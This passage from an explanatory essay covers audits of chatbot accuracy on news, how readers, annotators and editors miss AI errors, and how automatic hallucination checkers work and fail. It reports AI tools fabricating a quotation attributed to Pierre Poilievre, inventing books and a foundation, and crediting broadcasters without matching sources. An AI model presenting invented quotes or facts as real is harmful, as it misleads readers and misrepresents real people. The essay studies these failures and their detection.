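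Auditors also have to decide how to treat claims without citations. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of overviews on medical questions, identified 24,060 statements but could score only 12,175 against a cited source. The rest had no citation or cited a page that the software could not recover. The study reports uncited statements separately, so they don't lower its main score. The EBU's audit counted an answer without links as a significant failure.

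### Trick questions and repeated questions

The most favourable result for chatbots comes from questions designed to mislead them. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on 15 false stories that China, Iran and Russia, or actors aligned with them, had spread since December 2025. Each story was the basis for a neutral question and a leading one. For instance, after Russia shelled a historic monastery in Kyiv and blamed Ukraine, the leading question was why Ukraine had bombed it. All six chatbots rejected that premise.

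Overall, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that nothing challenged the story in 12 of the chatbots' 180 answers (7%) and 18 of the search engines' 120 pages of results (15%). The AI summaries above the search results did worse than the links below them, although most of the 62 that appeared still debunked the story. Google's summaries did well, but Bing's appeared for fewer than half of the questions and usually failed to debunk the story.

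NPR passed a page of search results if even one relevant link did not repeat the falsehood uncritically. This standard is generous to the search engines, since a reader might click on another link, so it makes the chatbots' lead more impressive. But one of the four search engines was Yandex, which is Russian. If Yandex accounted for many of the 18 failures, the chatbots' lead over Google would be smaller than their lead over the four search engines combined.

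NPR's reviewers checked the gist of each answer, not every sentence. An answer that correctly blamed Russia for the shelling but got the date wrong would pass. This is reasonable for a test of propaganda, but the 7% therefore excludes most of the errors that matter in an obituary.

Models are also more likely to reject a false story that somebody has already debunked. Abu-Fadel cites research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, in which models rejected 93% of false stories that a certified fact-checker had covered and 76% of those that none had. Fact-checkers are unlikely to cover a false obituary of a private person, such as a retired nurse.

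Unlike the other audits, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026 by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, repeated its questions, putting the same ones to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's staff marked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility (which includes balance on contested subjects). The questions ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers.

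Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive questions. Some answers presented old figures or policies as current, and several described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied in all four nations. A few were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

A chatbot could get a question wrong one day and right the next. Auditors who ask each question once can still estimate an average error rate, but their results don't show a user much about a particular answer. Suppose an editor hears that a chatbot got a date of death wrong on Sunday and tries the same question on Monday. The editor may see the right date and conclude that the complaint was mistaken.

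Two months earlier, Full Fact had published a much more negative article about chatbots that gave misinformation when asked about false claims then circulating. In an earlier case, the chatbot Grok had identified footage of a fire in Glasgow as an incident in Tel Aviv. The two reports are consistent because the article collected mistakes about new rumours, for which a search may find little except the rumour, while many of the benchmark's questions have official answers.

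The table shows how little the headline rates have in common.

| Audit | What the auditors counted | What made it a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU | Answers to news questions | Any significant issue, including missing links | 45% |
| Oumi, February 2026 | Answers to hard factual questions | The wrong answer to the question | 9% |
| Oumi, February 2026 | Claims in those answers | No support in the linked passages | 33% |
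| Xu and colleagues | Claims in answers to popular searches | No support in the cited pages, or conflict with or between them | 11% |
| NPR, chatbots only | Answers about propaganda | No challenge to the false story | 7% |

These rates don't measure whether people would be better informed without AI. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested this by having people research political issues with either a chatbot or an ordinary internet search. Their knowledge improved by almost exactly the same amount either way. This is weak evidence about obscure people, because political issues have plenty of good coverage, but it is a fair reply to comparisons between chatbots and a perfect source.

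### Have the answers improved?

The BBC is the only broadcaster in the EBU's audit with results from two rounds. Its journalists found significant issues in 51% of 362 answers from December 2024 and in 37% of 237 answers from May and June 2025. A drop that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Significant inaccuracies fell less, from 31% to 25%, and a difference of that size would appear in samples this small roughly one time in ten even if nothing had changed.

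Two differences between the rounds bias the comparison in opposite directions. The first round used paid versions of three of the four assistants and the second used only free ones, which would tend to hide some of the improvement. But the second round also had fewer questions about developing stories, because 22 broadcasters had to agree on the questions well in advance, and that would exaggerate the improvement.

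NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots repeated false claims about the news 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% of the time a year later. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, according to NewsGuard figures that the EBU quotes. Because the chatbots stopped declining to answer, they gave more good answers as well as more bad ones. The share of responses that neither declined nor repeated the false claim rose from 51% to 65%.

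The four assistants in the EBU's study also rarely refused to answer, declining 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), compared with 3% in the BBC's first round.

A more recent NewsGuard audit, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), found that ten Western chatbots failed 24% of the time. The drop from the previous year's 35% does not show that chatbots improved, because the newer audit used only pro-China claims and counted refusals as failures. Refusals were the main reason that the Chinese chatbots failed 53% of the time.

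The BBC's and Oumi's results together make it likely that accuracy has improved on questions with a settled answer. The evidence on links is worse, at least for Google. The EBU's percentages are also out of date. The ChatGPT answers in its audit came from GPT-4o, which OpenAI had replaced in the free version before the report came out.

### From one claim to a whole obituary

A small error rate per claim can still spoil a large share of finished texts. Suppose an obituary of Ruth Calloway makes 30 claims, and the model has a 98% chance of getting each one right. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole obituary is right is 0.98 multiplied by itself 30 times:

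chance of an error-free text = (accuracy per claim)^(number of claims) = 0.98^30 ≈ 0.55

So 45% of such obituaries would contain at least one error. Raising the accuracy to 99.5% per claim would reduce that to 14%.

| Accuracy per claim | 10 claims | 30 claims | 60 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 5% |
| 98% | 82% | 55% | 30% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 55% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 86% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 94% |

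The model would need to get about 99.83% of claims right, or make about one mistake in every 585, to have a 95% chance of writing a 30-claim obituary without errors.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, meaning that one mistake makes another neither more nor less likely, and that every claim is equally hard to get right. Neither is true of real obituaries. A model that has confused Ruth Calloway with someone of the same name will probably get her job, home town and husband all wrong, and it is more likely to get the name of a large hospital right than the year she started there.

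The number of obituaries with no errors depends on how the errors cluster, even when the average error rate is the same. If 100 obituaries make 30 claims each and 98% of the claims are correct, 60 of the 3,000 claims are wrong, an average of 0.6 per obituary. The number of obituaries with no errors can then range from 40, if no obituary has more than one error, to 98, if two obituaries contain all 60. If errors occur independently, about 55 obituaries have none, which is towards the lower end of that range.

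We can use Xu and colleagues' data to check whether errors in real text occur independently, although the study measured whether sources supported the claims rather than whether the claims were true. It found support for 89% of claims, with about 13 claims per overview. If each claim's support were independent of the others, roughly 22% of overviews of that length would have support for every claim. The actual share was 41.9%. Some of the difference arises because the overviews varied in length and short ones are more likely to be fully supported, but unsupported claims probably also clustered in particular overviews.

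Nobody has published a per-claim accuracy rate for AI-written obituaries, so we don't know which row of the table applies to Calloway's. If errors in obituaries cluster as they seem to in Google's overviews, more drafts will have no errors than the table predicts, and a draft with one known mistake is more likely than average to contain others.

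## Why do readers and editors miss the errors?

Ruth Calloway's daughter probably knows most of the 30 facts in her mother's obituary, but she may still miss a wrong one. In a standard demonstration of this, psychologists ask people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most answer "two", including people who know that the ark was Noah's. They miss the error because Moses is similar enough to Noah and the question directs their attention to the animals.

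Language models' mistakes are often plausible enough to be missed. If a draft obituary reads "Ruth met Tom, a doctor at the hospital, in 1963", their daughter may be checking the year. She knows her father was a porter, but she may still miss the error because "doctor" fits the sentence so well.

### Fluent text

In *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, Song and Schwarz (2008) asked the Moses question in two fonts. Nearly nine in ten people missed the mistake when the font was easy to read, but only about half missed it when the font was hard to read. The experiment was small, and hard-to-read fonts don't always make people more careful. In *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015) pooled experiments on trick maths problems and found no benefit from such fonts.

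Ease of reading also affects what people believe. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read on a white background. People judged the hard-to-read statements true about half the time, as often as they would by guessing, and the easy-to-read ones more often.

Repetition has a similar effect, probably because a familiar statement takes less effort to read. Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010) combined 51 studies in *The Truth About the Truth* and found that repetition raised ratings of truth by about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, a moderate effect. So a reader who saw the false report of Brian Vastag's death on several of the six sites that carried it might have believed it more each time, even if the sites had copied each other.

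These experiments used trivia, so they don't show how many errors people miss in an obituary. But fluency probably misleads readers of AI text in particular. When people write in a hurry, their prose and their facts often both suffer, so readers can treat clumsy writing as a warning. "Useless at 42" was clumsy enough to make readers suspicious, but ChatGPT described Brandon Hunter's imaginary foundation in a smooth sentence with no such sign of error.

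### Relying on the machine

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output and look less hard for its mistakes. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured it with a simulated flying task in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Some participants had a computer aid that told them when a gauge needed attention, and others had only the gauges. When the aid missed an event, the people using it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for people without it. Both groups could see the gauges, but the people with the aid had apparently stopped watching them closely.

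Experts also accept wrong suggestions from software. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans to classify, along with classifications that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the scans correctly and the most experienced 82%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 20% and 46%.

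Someone who checks a birth date in a draft against the family's notes should do much better than these radiologists, because the date either matches or it doesn't, while reading a scan takes judgement. The flying experiment is more worrying for obituaries because it suggests that people may not check at all.

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues had people research cars with either ordinary search or a tool built on a language model. People with the AI tool finished faster and did about as well when its information was right, but they tended to accept its mistakes. Colouring parts of the answer to show how confident the model was helped them catch many more of these mistakes. This depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong, which is not always the case.

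In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer questions with a chatbot's help. When the chatbot explained its answer, people relied on it more, whether the answer was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. An explanation is fluent text from the same model as the answer, so it gives readers little independent evidence, while a source gives them a way to check the answer.

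Some older experiments tested whether accountability, training or a second person reduced the errors people make when they rely on automated aids. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that people made fewer of these errors when they had to answer for their accuracy. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), by the same researchers and a colleague, people trained about automation bias were less likely to follow a wrong instruction from the aid, but they missed as many of the events it failed to mention as untrained people did. Two-person crews in that study did no better than people working alone.

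If the same holds for text, telling Calloway's daughter that chatbots make mistakes might help her catch a false statement about her father but not notice that a grandchild was left out.

### What trained annotators miss

Researchers who study summaries rely on people to mark them as faithful or unfaithful. Under the usual rule, a single unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) suspected that annotators instead pass a summary if most of it is right.

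Most collections of marked summaries record only one overall verdict for each, so the researchers could not see what the annotators had thought of each sentence. Instead, they had five language models judge every sentence, giving it 1 if the source supported it and 0 if not. They then combined the scores in two ways:

- The minimum is 1 only if every sentence is faithful, which is the strict rule.
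- The mean gives partial credit.

A summary with two faithful sentences and one unfaithful one has a minimum score of 0 and a mean score of 0.67. If annotators follow the strict rule, their verdicts should match the minimum more closely than the mean. The researchers proved that this holds as long as the models don't misjudge too many sentences, and checked the models' accuracy by hand on a sample of 100 summaries.

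The human verdicts matched the mean more closely than the minimum for all five models in two of the four collections, and for three of the five models in the other two. The differences were modest. In HaluEval, the largest collection, the most accurate model's scores correlated with the verdicts at 0.47 using the mean and 0.39 using the minimum, where 1 would be a perfect match.

The researchers also looked for summaries that had passed even though all five models objected to at least one sentence. A reviewer from the team then compared some of the disputed sentences with the sources.

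| Collection | Passed summaries to which all five models objected | Disputed sentences the reviewer found unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 14% | 24 of 27 |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 22 of 28 |

The two highest percentages, for AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, are the least trustworthy. In AggreFact-Other, the software that split the text into sentences often produced fragments, and the reviewer couldn't judge 54% of the pieces in a sample. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) does not list HaluEval among the collections with human-verified labels, and notes that a model wrote HaluEval's false content on request. Its verdicts may therefore be weak evidence of how people read.

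The remaining figures, 2% and 7%, are probably too low, because all five models had to flag the same sentence, and in AggreFact-CNN the models tended to miss subtle errors that the human reviewer noticed. Zhang and colleagues also showed by simulation that the correlation test can miss a lot of averaging. In DiverSumm, the mean and the minimum would match the verdicts equally well even if annotators averaged 40% of the time.

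Another of their tests avoids some of these problems. It used two further collections in which people had marked each sentence separately, and the researchers had models judge the individual claims within each sentence. The human marks again matched the mean claim score better than the lowest one, this time in every comparison. A sentence such as "Ruth Calloway, a retired nurse from Duluth, died on 3 March at 84" could therefore pass because four of its five claims are right.

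Zhang and colleagues suggest that checking every part of a long text takes so much effort that people rely on an overall impression instead. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the experiments on automation bias, in which people with an aid stopped checking things they could easily have checked.

Chen and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon, found that individual annotators made many mistakes even when they judged each sentence. To build TRIVIA+, a collection of AI answers, the researchers had 18 people fluent in English compare the answers with the reference texts. After two rounds of training, with feedback on systematic errors, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and two annotators who agreed were right 89% of the time.

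The researchers suspect that long reference texts were to blame. Half of the texts were under about 2,800 characters, but the longest ran to 94,000, or roughly 15,000 words. To confirm that a claim has no support anywhere in a text like that, the annotator has to read all of it. (A language model doing a similar job was right about 75% of the time.)

The 77% measures the annotators' accuracy, not the share of errors they caught. In the finished collection, 35% of answers contained a hallucination, so somebody who approved every answer without reading it would have been right about 65% of them. The 77% and 65% aren't strictly comparable, because the annotators marked sentences rather than whole answers, but they show why accuracy can overstate how well a checker finds mistakes.

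The 89% also needs some care, because it covers only the cases where two people agreed. Suppose two annotators are each right 77% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. Both would be right about 59% of the time (0.77 × 0.77). If there are only two possible verdicts, both would be wrong, and so agree, about 5% of the time (0.23 × 0.23). They would then be right in about 92% of the cases where they agree (59 of every 64 or so). With more possible verdicts, the figure would be higher, since two people who are both wrong might choose different wrong answers.

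The actual figure, 89%, is slightly lower, so both people probably misjudged some sentences for the same reason. A second reader still helps, partly because disagreements show where to look again. Chen and colleagues brought in two more annotators when the first two disagreed, and sometimes another two after that.

A second person helped here but not in the flying experiment. One likely reason is that each annotator gave a separate verdict, whereas crew members can each assume that the other is watching the gauges. Two relatives who read the same draft together may be more like the crew.

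### Readers who don't open the links

The annotators at least had the source in front of them and instructions to compare it with the answer. A reader of an AI summary usually has to open a link to see the source, and has less reason to check it.

Surveys give very different impressions of how much people trust AI answers. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) covers nine countries, including Argentina, Japan and the United Kingdom. Simon (2026), a co-author of the report, writes in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that 75% of people who used AI for factual questions trusted the answers, as did 72% of those who used it for news.

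The same institute's *Digital News Report 2026* found much less trust. According to Press Gazette, only a fifth of people worldwide said they trusted chatbots' answers, compared with 37% who trusted the news in general. In the UK, the figure for chatbots was 6%. But only 10% of people worldwide use chatbots for news each week, so most respondents were judging something they don't regularly use for news. People who distrust chatbots presumably avoid them, which would make users more trusting than non-users.

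How much people say they trust AI summaries also depends on the wording of the question and the product it asks about. When YouGov asked 2,001 British adults in February 2025 about AI summaries in search results, 42% considered them trustworthy and 35% did not.

Readers may miss errors more because they use AI for convenience than because they trust it. Simon reports that 64% of people chose speed and ease as a main reason for using AI, while only 21% said they got more reliable information from it than from other sources. Someone who uses a chatbot to save time is unlikely to spend long checking the answer, even if they doubt it.

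In a British survey by Ipsos for the Association of Online Publishers, only 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click on at least one media link in an answer. The figure was 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for Google's AI Mode, which answers in a chat (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*). The association has an interest in drawing attention to the problem because publishers lose money when people don't click.

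Other surveys found higher figures. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, cites the *Digital News Report* as finding that 42% of chatbot users always or often click through to the original news sources. iMEdD Lab cites a figure of 4% from the same report. The two are probably consistent, because 42% of the 10% who use chatbots for news is about 4% of everybody. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that, among people who had seen AI answers in search, 33% said they always or often clicked on the links and 28% said they rarely or never did.

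All of these figures are self-reported, so they may overstate how often people click, and a click doesn't mean the reader found the sentence supporting the claim. But the 2025 report also found that many people say they verify answers about health or politics, where a mistake could matter to them. A reader looking up an old colleague's date of death may not feel the same need.

People can also rely on a familiar name instead of checking. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) reports that in the Ipsos survey of 1,000 people, more than 90% trust an AI answer if they completely trust the source it cites. That share falls to about 25% if they feel neutral about the source and about 10% if they completely distrust it.

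Readers can reasonably judge an answer by its source if the source contains the claim, but a citation shows only that the software named a page. Gemini often credited broadcasters without a matching link, and Apple's false alert about Luigi Mangione appeared under the BBC's name. In such cases, readers wrongly trust the model because they have good reason to trust the broadcaster.

### Newsrooms where a person was responsible

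Journalists have more reason than most readers to check for errors, since their names or their employers' names are on the work. On 14 April 2026, the *New York Times* published an article about Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, winning a majority after members of other parties joined his. It quoted the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, as saying that the defectors from his own party should resign that night "if these turncoats have any shred of integrity left". Poilievre never said this, according to *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* (Cyca, 2026).

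The newspaper's Canada bureau chief had used an AI tool to find Poilievre's latest public remarks. The *Times* told Cyca that the tool supplied a link to a video of a speech and what looked like quotations transcribed from it. One of the quotations was actually the model's summary of his comments.

The reporter had the link to the video but did not play it to check the remark. The supposed transcript seemed to make watching unnecessary. The invented remark was also plausible for an opposition leader who had just lost members to the government, so an editor reading the article would have had little reason to question it.

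The newspaper's AI policy required journalists to vet the facts and editors to review the work. An editor who reviews only the finished article can judge whether a quotation is plausible, but needs the recording to verify it. It isn't publicly known whether any editor asked for a recording. The editors' note, which Willison (2026) reproduces, mentions only that the reporter should have checked.

A reader called Iris found the error by looking through Poilievre's March speeches. The day after publication, she replied to the reporter's Bluesky post, saying she couldn't find the remark in them. By then it had also appeared in print, on page A7, according to *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*.

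The replacement wording came from an April speech in which Poilievre said that constituents should be able to petition to remove a member who switches parties. This is milder than demanding immediate resignations, so the invented quotation misrepresented his position as well as his words.

In the same month, the *Sacramento Bee* published an AI-rewritten article about sexual assault allegations against Eric Swalwell, who has since resigned from Congress, and one sentence confused the experiences of different women. The paper's owner, McClatchy, uses an AI tool to rewrite its journalists' articles for different audiences. CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026) reports that the journalists behind the original article had reviewed the new version and missed the mistake.

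McClatchy's account is milder. An executive said the reviewers had confirmed the article was factual, and that an editor later changed a line because it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement. In either account, the reviewers did not establish who had said what. Like other conflations, this one was hard to spot by reading alone. To catch it, the reporters would have had to trace each statement back to a particular woman.

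The company had also told its journalists that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts", according to CJR. If the reporters believed this, they had less reason to trace its claims. CJR adds that the tool gave them extra work, since they had to look for mistakes they would never have made themselves.

The *Daily Beast* tried a more limited use of AI, having it write "cheats", the site's 150-word summaries of news stories. Arana (2026), in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*, reports that an error got through despite the experiment's guardrails. Whatever safeguard stood between the draft and publication therefore failed. The short format did not prevent the error, although comparing 150 words with the original story should take only a few minutes.

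Work can also pass through several organisations without anyone checking it. In 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* and the *Philadelphia Inquirer* published a summer reading list that credited real authors with books that did not exist. A freelancer had used AI to produce the list for King Features, a company that supplies material to newspapers. Searching for each title in a library catalogue would have exposed the fake books, but each organisation may have assumed that the previous one had checked the list.

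Editors have sometimes caught fake "journalists" submitting AI-written work before it was published, according to *AI in journalism*, Tobitt's (2026) running list of such cases. But the *Mississippi Free Press* published an AI-written column under an invented author's name, and staff became suspicious only when the invoice had a different name on it.

Lists like this can't show how often editors miss errors, because the mistakes editors catch and the ones nobody notices rarely become news. They are more useful for showing how people discover errors. Iris went back to the speeches, and the staff in Mississippi had an invoice to compare with a byline. In both cases, the published text had already seemed fine to the people who read it.

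## Can software do the checking instead of a person?

Iris caught the invented Poilievre quotation by reading the speeches it supposedly came from. People often skip this kind of comparison because it is tedious, but it also looks like the easiest part of checking to automate. An automatic checker is software, often itself a language model, that judges whether a source supports each claim. It can compare all 30 claims in Ruth Calloway's obituary with the family's notes, and a draft that reads well won't make it stop early. Xu and colleagues used one to check far more claims in Google's overviews than a newsroom could look up by hand.

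### Looking up each claim

*FActScore* (2023) set the pattern for checking one claim at a time. A language model first splits a text into claims, and the software then checks each one against a chosen source. The score is the share of claims that the source supports.

Suppose the draft reads "Ruth met Tom, a doctor at the hospital, in 1963". According to the notes, the couple met in 1963 at the hospital where Tom worked, but the notes don't include his job.

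| Claim | Do the notes support it? |
|---|---|
| Ruth met Tom. | Yes |
| They met in 1963. | Yes |
| Tom worked at the hospital. | Yes |
| Tom was a doctor. | No |

The sentence scores 75%, and the software flags the last claim. Calloway's daughter might overlook that claim, but the program has to assess it separately.

Newer systems keep the two steps but change the models or the lookup. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version. The checkers in the two audits of Google's overviews checked claims against the pages Google cited.

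*OpenFActScore* also states that the method assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. All three assumptions are doubtful for obituaries. People could argue over whether the notes support "devoted to her patients". A wrong name for a son lowers the score only as much as a wrong hobby. And if the notes give 1941 as Calloway's birth year but a scanned birth certificate gives 1940, the result depends on which page the software finds first.

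The method can also miss a conflation, as it did with the Dick Hanley biography. It doesn't detect omissions either, and *FActScore* acknowledges that a model can raise its score by writing fewer facts. A program could look for omissions by splitting the notes into claims and searching the draft for each one. That would flag a missing grandchild, but it would also flag every anecdote the daughter had left out on purpose.

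### Testing whether the source implies a sentence

Another method uses a small model trained to judge whether one passage implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. To check a draft, the software pairs the draft's sentences with passages from the source, scores each pair, and combines the scores. If Calloway's date of death in the notes is 3 March, "She died on 8 March" should get a very low score.

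These models need little computing power. HHEM, the checker behind Vectara's original leaderboard, has a version with 110 million parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. But a test that compares one sentence with another can fail when the evidence for a claim is spread across the source. For example, "She nursed for 40 years" may depend on a starting date on page 1 of the notes and a retirement date on page 9.

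Tamber and colleagues compared HHEM with other checkers on four collections of summaries that people had marked. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad summaries the checker flags and the share of good ones it passes. Tossing a coin would score 50%. HHEM averaged about 66% when it judged whole summaries. A larger specialised model, Bespoke-MiniCheck, averaged 73.5%, and GPT-4o, a general chatbot model, reached 77.4% with its best instructions.

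Splitting the summaries into claims first did not always help. It raised HHEM's score on the hardest collection, FaithBench, from 53% to 67%, but GPT-4o did better on average when it judged whole summaries. (HHEM was one of the checkers whose disagreements determined which articles went into FaithBench, so that collection may be unusually hard for it.)

### Asking a second model to judge

A general language model can check a draft without special training. The user gives it the source and the draft and asks it to find anything in the draft that the source doesn't support. Unlike a small model that compares sentences, it can read the source as a whole and connect information on page 1 with information on page 9.

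FaithJudge, which Tamber and colleagues developed, gives the judge examples as well. Each FaithBench article has ten summaries by different models. To judge one of them, FaithJudge shows a language model the other nine, with the words that annotators marked as hallucinated, the label they gave each one, and references to the article. OpenAI's o3-mini was the best judge, with these results:

| Annotators' label | Summaries | Number that FaithJudge flagged |
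|---|---|---|
| Unwanted hallucination | 396 | 322 (81%) |
| Questionable | 67 | 38 (57%) |
| Benign addition | 84 | 34 (40%) |
| No hallucination | 203 | 27 (13%) |

Its balanced accuracy was 84%, compared with 69% at best for the same model without the examples. The improvement depends on people having already marked other summaries of the same article. Nobody has marked nine other drafts of Calloway's obituary, so her family would have to use a judge without examples.

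Chen and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an ordinary judge of their TRIVIA+ answers. It flagged 82% of the answers that contained a hallucination, but 40% of its flags were false alarms. Long sources made every checker worse. On a scale that combines missed errors with false alarms, where 1 is perfect, the judge's score fell from 0.71 for sources under 1,000 characters to 0.62 for those over 5,000. The score of a model the researchers had trained for the task fell from 0.73 to 0.50.

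The kind of error in the test matters even more. On the same scale, specially trained models scored 0.996 on errors that a language model had written on request, but only 0.66 to 0.67 on errors that had occurred naturally. A vendor's claim of 99% accuracy is therefore weak evidence of reliability unless the vendor explains where the test errors came from.

### Sampling several answers

The other methods all need a source to compare with. If a chatbot writes from memory, the software can instead send it the same question several times, with some randomness in how it answers, and check whether the answers agree. The three different birthdays that a chatbot gave for Adam Tauman Kalai would fail this test.

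One version, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning and measures how scattered they are:

semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the share of answers in the first group, p₂ the share in the second, and so on. If ten answers all give the same birthday, the entropy is 0. If they split evenly between two dates, it is 0.69, and if they give ten different dates, it is 2.30. The software flags answers if their entropy is above some threshold.

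This is a good way to detect guessing, but it measures only whether an answer is stable. If a model's training ended before Tom Calloway died, it may produce the same wrong answer, that he is alive, ten times out of ten. True statements can also vary from one answer to the next. When Chen and colleagues tried a popular sampling checker, SelfCheckGPT, on an older collection of question-and-answer pairs, it flagged more than 90% of the bad answers, but only about one flag in five was right. It did better on TRIVIA+, where the stronger of two versions found 73% of the bad answers and 63% of its flags were right.

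### Machine verdicts against human labels

Most of these scores depend on the human labels being correct. But annotators make mistakes, and they tend to pass summaries that are mostly right, so some of a checker's apparent false alarms may be errors that people missed. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* by re-examining cases where models had disagreed with the labels.

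The researchers used two collections of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval, which experts had labelled years earlier. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash read each article and its summary, then had to copy out any unsupported words and give a reason. The researchers turned off the models' extended reasoning or set it to the minimum. Two team members separately reviewed cases where the two models and the original label did not all agree, then discussed any differences. They reviewed all 41 of these cases in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval.

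| | QAGS-C | SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries in the collection | 235 | 1,600 |
| Disputed cases that the team reviewed | 41 | 100 |
| Original labels that the team overturned | 22 | 78 |
| Cases in which the team sided with both models against the label | 15 of 21 | 55 of 63 |
| GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on the old and new labels | 86.0%, 90.2% | 88.7%, about 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on the old and new labels | 87.7%, 96.2% | 86.9%, about 90.7% |

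(The new figures for SummEval are estimates, which assume that the 142 cases nobody reviewed would have gone the same way as the first 100.)

This is strong evidence in favor of software checkers. SummEval counts a summary as faithful only if all three experts gave it full marks for consistency with the article. The 100 disputed cases included 61 such summaries that at least one model had flagged, and the reviewers found a hallucination in 56 of them. In QAGS-C, Gemini agreed with the revised labels on 96% of summaries, while the original labels, each from three experts, agreed with them on 91%. Neither model was its maker's most capable even at the time.

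The models were less reliable when they passed a summary than when they flagged one. When both models flagged a summary that the experts had passed, the reviewers agreed with the models in 43 of 44 cases. When both models passed a summary that the experts had flagged, the reviewers agreed with the models in only 27 of 40 cases. In the other 13, both models had missed a hallucination that the experts had caught. An editor who used these models would have good reason to take their flags seriously and to be more careful with the summaries they passed.

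The study's design favoured the models in several ways. The reviewers saw the models' reasons before deciding, which may have made them more inclined to agree. If the reviewers disagreed after discussion, a majority vote settled the case, and the models had two of the five votes. Nobody reopened the cases in which the models and the label agreed, so if they had all missed a hallucination, the models' verdict would still count as correct. The articles were also short, averaging under 400 words.

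Still, the reviewers would have had to be very suggestible for this to explain 56 out of 61. The models had quoted the exact words they flagged, so a reviewer could check those words against the article instead of trusting the models' explanations.

Newer models are probably better checkers. Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the gaps in the abilities of Anthropic's latest model are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". That is one experienced user's impression, but some organisations have begun to rely on models too. Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the group dropped a basic chart-making task from the tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. On the remaining tasks, the best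 models met 65% of the requirements, and the researchers write that a person still has to find and fix each mistake. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the one Mollick praised, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Models from 2025 seem to have been further from replacing people when they had no source text to check against. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) had models look for errors in 400 real conversations from 2023 between people and chatbots, and judged the results insufficient for practical use. The human annotators agreed only moderately (0.59, where 1 is perfect), so bad labels may again account for part of the shortfall.

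### When the writer and the checker make the same mistake

A check is less useful if the model that wrote the draft also does the checking. If it wrote "Tom was a doctor" because doctors often work in hospitals, it may fail to flag the claim for the same reason.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied false answers that a model repeats. For each question, they collected the model's most likely answer and 15 more generated with some randomness. They called an error "self-consistent" if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing. They then measured how often a detection method rated a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, where 0.5 is chance. Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors. It did worse than chance in most tests on self-consistent errors because those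 answers never varied in meaning, while some of the right ones did.

Larger models made far fewer of the errors that varied from one sample to the next, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. The models tested are now old, and the largest had 72 billion parameters, so the trend may not hold for today's best systems. If it does, then as models improve, a growing share of their remaining errors will be ones that sampling can't detect.

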